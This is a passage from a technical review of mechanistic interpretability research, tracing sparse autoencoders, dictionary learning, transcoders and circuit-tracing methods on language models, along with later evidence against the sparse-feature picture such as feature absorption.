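If features 2 and 3 are both active at strength 1, then h = (−1, 0). The dot products are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the autoencoder outputs only half of each active feature's strength. An algorithm that searched all the combinations that produce h for the one with the smallest total strength would find the correct answer, (0, 1, 1). A single pass through an encoder can't do this search, so it depends more heavily on few features being active together.

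Bricken and colleagues tried several of these stronger algorithms but chose the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activation vectors and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot read. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a language model is surely not doing that. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have about the same ability to separate features.

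The researcher has to choose two numbers, the penalty α and the dictionary size n. A higher α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. A larger dictionary allows a better reconstruction at the same sparsity, but it takes more compute to train, and some of its units may stop firing. Neither number follows from the theory, because nobody knows how many features a model has.

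### From the visual cortex to BERT

Sparse coding became well known through work by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1996 and 1997. They learned a dictionary for small patches of nature photographs, and its entries resembled short edges at particular positions and angles. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to similar edges, so Olshausen and Field suggested that V1 might use a sparse code.

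Later researchers, including Sanjeev Arora's group, applied dictionary learning to word embeddings. In one decomposition, the vector for "apple" contains a fruit direction with a weight of 0.16 and a mobile technology direction with a weight of 0.22.

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues extended the idea to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. The paper appeared in March 2021, nine months before *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

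They studied the 768-dimensional vectors that BERT produces after each of its 12 layers. Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, they learned one dictionary of directions for all the layers. Their algorithm alternated between finding the best strength for each direction in each vector and adjusting the directions themselves. Training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

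With a single dictionary, researchers could follow one direction through the network. Direction 30 responded to the word "left". Its strongest examples mixed several senses of the word at the input, but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb, as in "he has left". A simple classifier using only this direction's strength could tell whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

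Other directions developed in later layers. One activated on measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6 fit this description, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another activated on text that repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were. Yun and colleagues did not identify a mechanism for this, and the account of induction heads came out later that year.

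Yun and colleagues also tested some directions on sentences they wrote themselves. One direction had a strength of 9.5 on a string of adjectives in a music review. Its strength was 9.2 with different adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, 6.2 with neutral ones, and 0 on an unrelated sentence. Apart from such tests and the one on "left", the evidence came from the examples on which each direction was strongest. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out the weaknesses of such examples the following month. Yun and colleagues never edited BERT's activations, so they could not tell whether BERT used these directions.

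### Recovering known features

The theory of superposition gave researchers a new reason to use the method and a way to test it. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety company. They generated artificial activations from twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, combining only a few at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder received only the sums, and the researchers then compared its directions with the true ones:

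MMCS = (1/N)·Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

This measure averages the similarity between each of the N true directions gᵢ and the learned direction most similar to it. A value of 1 means the autoencoder has found every feature.

Sharkey and his colleagues had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, and it did when the penalty was too low. But over a roughly tenfold range of penalties, it recovered almost all the true features, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the right features, but this simple method can find them if they exist and the penalty is suitable.

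The true features of a real model are unknown, so Conjecture's researchers could not check the learned directions against them and looked for indirect signs of a correct dictionary. For instance, two dictionaries of different sizes should agree if both are large enough to contain all the features. On a small six-layer language model, the signs differed from those on artificial data, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. Conjecture's report suggested, very tentatively, that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might represent more than 100,000 features. One of the researchers later regretted giving a number, because many readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

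### Better directions in small language models

The method produced clearer results on real models in September 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

Each direction was scored automatically. GPT-4 read text that activated the direction and wrote a short description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the direction would activate on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the early layers of the smaller model, learned directions scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, principal components or independent components. The advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 the learned directions did about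 as well as independent components, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives.

The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five directions in one dictionary, chosen only for their position in the list, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The clearest descriptions were for the digit 5 and for words beginning with W.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the directions affected the model's predictions, using the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They changed the stream along selected directions to make it resemble the stream for a sentence with a different name. They needed fewer learned directions than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. Dictionaries trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

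However, the autoencoders lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The researchers also had trouble with MLP layers, where so many autoencoder units never fired that there were sometimes fewer working units than neurons.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published their results on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They trained the model, whose MLP had 512 ReLU neurons, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In a model this shallow, a direction in the MLP layer affects the output scores almost linearly, so they could calculate which tokens each feature promotes.

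They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. More data made the features look sharper. Some units stopped firing during training, so the researchers repeatedly reset them to match activations the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. They excluded 168 features that never fired on 100 million test examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million.

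The encoder and decoder had separate weights, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used the same weights for both. Neel Nanda, who replicated the main results on another one-layer model, found that a typical feature's encoder (reading) and decoder (writing) directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. This fits what Garg and colleagues later argued, that a network may read a feature along one direction and write it along another.

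Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. In the SoLU experiments, raters had seen only the strongest activations. This time, the researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from all of them, and had Jermyn score the intervals separately. The scoring took into account his confidence in an explanation, how well the activations fitted it, and whether the tokens that the unit promoted made sense. The researchers considered units that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that he could not form any hypothesis.

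This is a large difference, but it comes from a single rater who had helped to develop the method, and from only 162 features and neurons. Features also scored higher than neurons in larger automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each unit and then tried to distinguish tokens that the unit promoted from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

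### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues also tested a few features in detail. They admitted to choosing ones that were easy to check, and Arabic script is a good example because its characters have their own codes. They scored every token s by

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is high if the token is much more likely in Arabic script than in text generally. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This proportion was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

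The feature's correlation with the Arabic-script score was 0.74. It did not fire on all Arabic text. For example, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", but a different feature fired in exactly those places.

The researchers then checked the feature's effect on the model. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and parts of them. When they subtracted the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script.

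No single neuron corresponded to the Arabic script feature. When the researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, they found only one example in Arabic script. The feature's direction had substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed its representation of Arabic script.

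Finally, they trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and decomposed it the same way. The second model had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 across 41 million tokens. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### How much of the layer the features replace

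To estimate how much of the MLP layer's work the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_zero the loss with the MLP activations set to zero and L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, then

share recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L₀) / (L_zero − L₀)

The 4,096 features recovered 79%, and a dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

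These figures do not mean that anyone understood 79% of the layer, because the calculation uses the exact strength of every feature on every token, whether or not the feature has a clear meaning. Weak activations were also often inconsistent with the features' descriptions. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test that would predict the strengths from the written descriptions, but running it on 100,000 features would have cost at least $12,500 for one text of 4,096 tokens. They also expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take many more features than the last.

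### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries added new features and also divided some of the features found in smaller ones into several. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, an encoding already known to activate some SoLU neurons. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

The three base64 features reflected real differences in the text. One fired mainly on letters and another on single digits. The digit feature predicted that the next token would not be a digit, which is correct because the model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token. The third seemed to follow no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

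Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These are unnecessary in an MLP layer, because a transformer can learn what usually follows a token without using an MLP. In larger dictionaries, such features split by context, so "P" had several features, each with its own predictions. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" for the same reason.

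When a larger dictionary split one feature into several, the new features had similar directions. They formed clusters, whereas the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model had spread out to reduce interference. Bricken and colleagues thought the main reason was that related features promote similar tokens, so the layer's output for them should also be similar. They suggested that a model may have a definite list of features, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones show in more detail. Alternatively, some features may be continuous families with no natural number of members, which a dictionary can keep dividing as it grows.

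### What an autoencoder's reward explains

Superposition predicts that a search like this one will find many sparse, meaningful directions. But the autoencoder gets a lower loss for sparse descriptions of any data, whether or not the network uses superposition.

In an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, activations are never negative, so a dictionary of 512 features that each copy one neuron would reconstruct every activation vector without error. The autoencoder learns other directions only because of the sparsity penalty, so whether its features explain the model depends on whether the sparse directions are the ones the model uses.

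The penalty can also lead the dictionary to learn features that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics text" along two perpendicular directions, and both are active at strength 1. Describing this with two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for "the in physics text", halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. If the dictionary has spare capacity, training therefore favours adding the combination, even if the model has no such feature. Bricken and colleagues recognised this risk, but they believed that the model does represent some of these combinations separately, because doing so allows sharper predictions.

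Other results also make it hard to treat a dictionary as a list of the model's true features. Cunningham and colleagues found no value of α at which the balance between accuracy and sparsity changed abruptly, and took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes similar experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The autoencoders found clear features for different ways of drawing each digit, but to reconstruct well they needed either many active features per image or almost as many features as there were training images. The features might have been just groups of similar images.

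Bricken and colleagues tried to separate the model's effect on the features from the data's by randomly shuffling the transformer's weights and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Most of the interpretable features responded to a single token. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality measures are broadly similar for random and trained transformers, so those measures alone can't show that a feature reflects what a model has learned.

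The edits to the model are much better evidence. The autoencoder was trained without the layer's output weights or the model's predictions, yet the Arabic feature promoted Arabic characters. Patterns in the text could explain why a direction responds to Arabic, but not why the trained output weights turn that direction into Arabic predictions. The match between two separately trained transformers is weaker support, because both were trained on the same text.

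This establishes that some of the directions are real parts of the computation, but, as with sparse probing, they could belong to a set of 512 directions rotated away from the neurons. Counting more than 512 features would rule this out, but feature splitting makes such a count hard to trust. A high interpretability score doesn't settle the question either, because Cunningham and colleagues got similar scores from dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues concluded only that they had become more confident in some version of the hypothesis. The variety of features, from DNA sequences to legal language, makes their increased confidence reasonable but doesn't prove the hypothesis.

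### Whether the method needed the theory

Yun and colleagues used the main parts of the method in early 2021. They assumed that a transformer's vectors are sparse sums of directions, learned a dictionary of these directions, and found that its entries were easier to interpret than single coordinates. They based their approach on work on word meanings and on the structure of the network. Their title includes the word "superposition", but only in the ordinary mathematical sense of a weighted sum.

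Yun and colleagues did not claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They wrote that a dictionary typically has more entries than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe Yun's dictionary as having fewer. The theory of superposition gave later researchers a reason to make dictionaries much larger and to apply them to neurons, which Yun and colleagues had not examined. It also gave them the idea of testing methods on artificial data with known features, and Sharkey and colleagues used such data to show that the simplest method was good enough. Their report opens with the theory as its motivation, and both 2023 papers built on that report.

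Dictionary learning did not depend on superposition theory, but the theory was a large part of why it developed so quickly in 2022 and 2023. The most convincing test in *Towards Monosemanticity* comes instead from the path expansion of 2021. Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's direction by the layer's output weights and the unembedding matrix to calculate which tokens the feature promotes. This calculation would work just as well in a model without superposition.

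## From features to circuits, 2024 to 2026

Bricken and colleagues had studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Nobody knew whether dictionary learning would work on a commercial model. Researchers studying a deep model also have to ask how later layers use the features that earlier ones compute, a question that mostly doesn't arise in a one-layer model.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

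Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features were quite abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

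To test this feature's effect, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such steering shows that a direction can control the output, but at ten times the normal maximum it provides less evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the units in that dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. All three dictionaries described a single point in the model, so they could not show how the model computed a feature or used it afterwards.

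### Why features alone do not give circuits

The obvious next step is to train dictionaries before and after an MLP layer and look for connections between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is difficult because each feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

The connection between two features depends on everything else in the text, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose an earlier feature adds 2 to the totals of neurons A and B, and a later feature increases with A and decreases equally with B. If other inputs have brought both totals to 1, the effects cancel and the connection is 0. If only B's total starts at −3 instead, B stays off and the connection is +2. If only A's does, the connection is −2. A real layer has thousands of neurons whose starting totals can change the connection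 in this way.

Researchers can still measure the connection on one input by changing the earlier feature and observing the later one. But if a feature for Polish surnames matters on that input, they don't know whether English surnames would have had the same effect. Averaging over many inputs loses information about each individual input.

### Imitating a layer with sparse units

A transcoder avoids these neurons by replacing them. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in the MLP layer's input x and tries to predict the layer's output. Training minimises

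L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and zᵢ is the activation of its unit i.

The result is itself an MLP layer, but it is much wider and only a few of its units are active at a time. Each unit, also called a feature, has an encoder vector e that it reads along and a decoder vector d that it writes along. At a single token position, feature i in one layer directly contributes

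zᵢ·(dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the total of feature j in a later layer, before that feature's ReLU. The first factor depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights. It is a virtual weight, like those Elhage and colleagues had defined between neurons in 2021.

The same calculation also works with token embeddings. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's embedding, without running the model on any text. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently detected surnames, mostly Polish ones.

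A head can also carry information from position s to position t. Its contribution to feature j is

Aₜₛ·(eⱼ·W_OV·xₛ)

where Aₜₛ is the attention weight and xₛ is the stream at the earlier position.

In a blinded comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The difference is negligible, which suggests that transcoders sacrifice little interpretability, although the researchers looked only at the strongest examples. Across models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat autoencoders at balancing sparsity against accuracy.

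Path expansion could not be extended through MLP layers because nobody could briefly describe when each neuron was active. A transcoder still has a nonlinearity for every unit, but if a unit has one clear meaning, it is possible to describe briefly when that unit is active. However, a transcoder is a separate network, so it may compute the same output differently from the original model.

### Building an attribution graph

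Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 turned this idea into a general procedure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers used it to test whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or relies on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

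1. **Replace the MLP layers.** The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. With the MLP layers swapped out, the whole network is called the replacement model.

2. **Correct it for one prompt.** At every layer and position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but only because the error terms force it to.

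3. **Calculate the edges.** The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. If a feature s has activation aₛ, its edge to a later feature t is aₛ·wₛₜ. The weight wₛₜ adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, either directly along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of one or more heads. Apart from constant terms, a feature's total before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

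4. **Prune the graph.** A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, the researchers took the absolute values of the edges and scaled them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, then N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length. Removing the least influential parts typically left a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, with a loss of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

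5. **Label and group the features.** The researchers interpreted the remaining features from example texts and from the tokens they promoted. They then grouped features with similar roles by hand, for example all those related to Texas.

6. **Intervene in the original model.** They changed groups of features in Haiku itself and compared the effects with those the graph predicted.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The model also uses a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

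The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Dallas features below zero, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The clearest result came from swapping features between prompts. The researchers ran a similar prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they activated these features while Haiku processed the original prompt, and suppressed the Texas features, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

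### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these, the simplified diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does.

The replacement model is a harder test of the features because it runs without error terms. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

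They also tested the graphs' predictions by removing one feature and measuring the effect on another. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are better evidence for short steps than for long chains.

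The interventions in the case studies are also less independent than they look. The researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's answer, such as to "Sacramento", are not automatic in this way, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important validation.

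For an analogy about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

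Sometimes the graph cannot explain what a model did. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but the graph could not show where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

### Connections that hold across prompts

Since virtual weights do not depend on the prompt, they might provide a map of the whole model. In practice, most such weights were hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. This is the interference that the theory of superposition predicts. Ameisen and colleagues reduced it by multiplying each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

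E[aᵢ·aⱼ] / E[aⱼ] · Vᵢⱼ

After this correction, many more of the strongest connections made sense. But the correction also discards connections in which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, because the two features are rarely active together.

Restricting the map to a narrow task worked better. For 36 + 59, Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit. The second path includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Virtual weights showed the same organisation across two-digit additions generally.

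An intermediate feature of this kind has to exist because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, such a feature's total is one contribution from each number added together. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, even though those numbers don't sum to 5.

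### Explaining where heads attend

The graphs were built with attention patterns frozen, so they left out half of the 2021 account of attention. They showed what heads copied through their OV circuits but not why the heads attended where they did. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph only linked the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". The theory of induction heads had also explained, in a two-layer model, why a head would attend to the earlier token.

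In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half. An attention score is xᵢᵀ·W_QK·xⱼ, and a dictionary describes each x as a sum of feature directions. If features have strengths c at the position that attends and c′ at the position it attends to, multiplying out the two sums gives

s = Σₖ Σₘ cₖ·c′ₘ·(dₖᵀ·W_QK·dₘ) + terms for biases and errors

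Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads mattered for each edge. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can skip many layers, and at each layer the effect may pass through any head or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes through one layer and 2,197 through three. Kamath and colleagues avoided these multiplying routes by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. An edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they could calculate each head's share. But these autoencoders do not replace the MLP layers, so connections through them again depend on the input. The researchers had also tried replacing attention layers or their outputs with sparse features, but errors built up from layer to layer.

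In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads first marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". The heads that then copied "Sally" had high scores for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers reduced the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", but only where a selected 3 to 10% of heads used them to compute attention. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This resembles the two-step mechanism from 2021, but the heads match broader categories as well as exact tokens.

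For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important heads attended to features that marked an option as correct. Moving those features to another option changed the answer. The researchers could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, expecting it to retrieve the colour and compare it with the statement. Instead, they found one set of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another that did so when it was wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features used for these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

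The method explains individual attention scores better than it explains whole attention patterns. A head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for other words are low. The negative terms contain this information, but researchers have to search for them by hand.

The number of possible feature pairs is also enormous, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that most interactions between query and key features were weak. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns such pairs into readable rules, much like the skip-trigrams of 2021 but with features in place of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's tool for examining attention heads across many texts as a counterpart to feature visualisation.

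### Which earlier idea each step uses

Circuit tracing combines ideas that arrived separately:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Replacing MLP layers with sparse, readable units | Dictionary learning |
| Adding error terms to match the original | Additivity of the residual stream |
| Calculating a direct connection between two features | Additivity |
| Following a feature's effect to another token | Additivity and the OV circuit, with attention frozen |
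| Explaining an attention score | The QK circuit, additivity and a dictionary |

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) names additivity as the key insight that makes this analysis possible. Without additivity, a connection could not be a simple dot product. The dictionary is easier to replace. Ameisen and colleagues noted that the later steps also work with ordinary neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues have since traced the multi-hop example with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are close to single neurons.

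### Circuit tracing by late 2026

Anthropic released open-source tools for tracing circuits in May 2025. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind helped replicate and extend the method. Much of the work since then has improved individual steps of it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among its layers differently for each token. With 360 active features per token, the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error term was 0.04 higher than when each layer had a fixed number. A measure that gives credit for partly explained paths rose by only 0.008.

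*ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping that researchers had done by hand. Applied to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it produced many groups that barely affected the answer. Steering several of them left the probability of "Austin" above 94%. But steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced that probability to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%, so at least some of the automatically labelled groups affect the answer.

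Other researchers have extended the method to images and to checking written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a transcoder for each MLP layer, with error terms, in models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends transcoders to FLUX.1, a model that generates images in several steps, but still freezes attention for each prompt. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks in attribution graphs for structural signs that a written reasoning step is wrong, which does not require interpreting the whole graph.

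Access to suitable transcoders still limits what outsiders can study. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how language models respond to people who express suicidal thoughts. The models in its main evaluation lacked either public weights or compatible transcoders, so the researchers traced three small open models instead. One of those also lacked transcoders, so they analysed its responses using a related model. They present the resulting graphs as descriptive, not as evidence of causal mechanisms.

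## Evidence against the feature picture, 2024 to 2026

Circuit tracing takes an assumption over from dictionary learning. It treats each activation vector as a sparse sum of fixed directions,

h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

with one number cᵢ for the strength of each feature, and it relies on a trained dictionary to find the directions. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers tested this assumption in several ways, and many of the results were bad for sparse autoencoders.

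Such results may reflect a flaw in the autoencoder or in the equation. An autoencoder may miss or distort features even if the equation describes the model perfectly, in which case researchers need a better algorithm. If some features need more than one number, the equation itself is wrong. Superposition is a separate claim and could still be true in both cases. Because a dictionary entry may not match a feature, it helps to call the entry a unit and keep the word "feature" for what the model represents.

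### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied units that seem to detect the first letter of a word. Every word's first letter is known, so researchers can list a unit's misses as well as its hits. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, unit 6510 responded to tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not respond to "short", although the model can tell that "short" begins with S.

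Unit 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of unit 6510's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Removing unit 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers first subtracted the S direction from the unit, removing the unit had no significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the unit for the word has absorbed part of the feature for the letter.

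The sparsity penalty causes absorption. The word "short" always begins with S, so an accurate description of the token needs two features, one for "short" and one for "begins with S". A single unit that combines them incurs a smaller penalty than two separate units, as with the unit for "the" in physics texts. That unit required spare capacity in the dictionary, but absorption doesn't, because a unit for "short" already exists and its direction only has to shift toward "begins with S".

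In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-unit autoencoder on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Because the features satisfied the equation exactly, absorption is a failure of the autoencoder and is not evidence against the equation.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The gap at the prefix "al-" in Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature may be an early example. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a unit as an alarm, because a unit that seems to detect deception could miss particular cases for no visible reason, and the examples that activate it would not reveal those cases.

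### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a model may have a definite list of features, which larger dictionaries show in more detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders approach such a list. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

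One test of completeness involved moving units between dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding a unit from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction if the unit carried new information, and usually made it worse if the smaller dictionary already covered that information. In a dictionary with 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest units in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3.

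A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its units are often compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It described each direction with about four of its 2,304 units. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original unit out of five 73% of the time. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave a large share of each unit unexplained. Even so, the results make it unlikely that any one dictionary size gives the true list of features.

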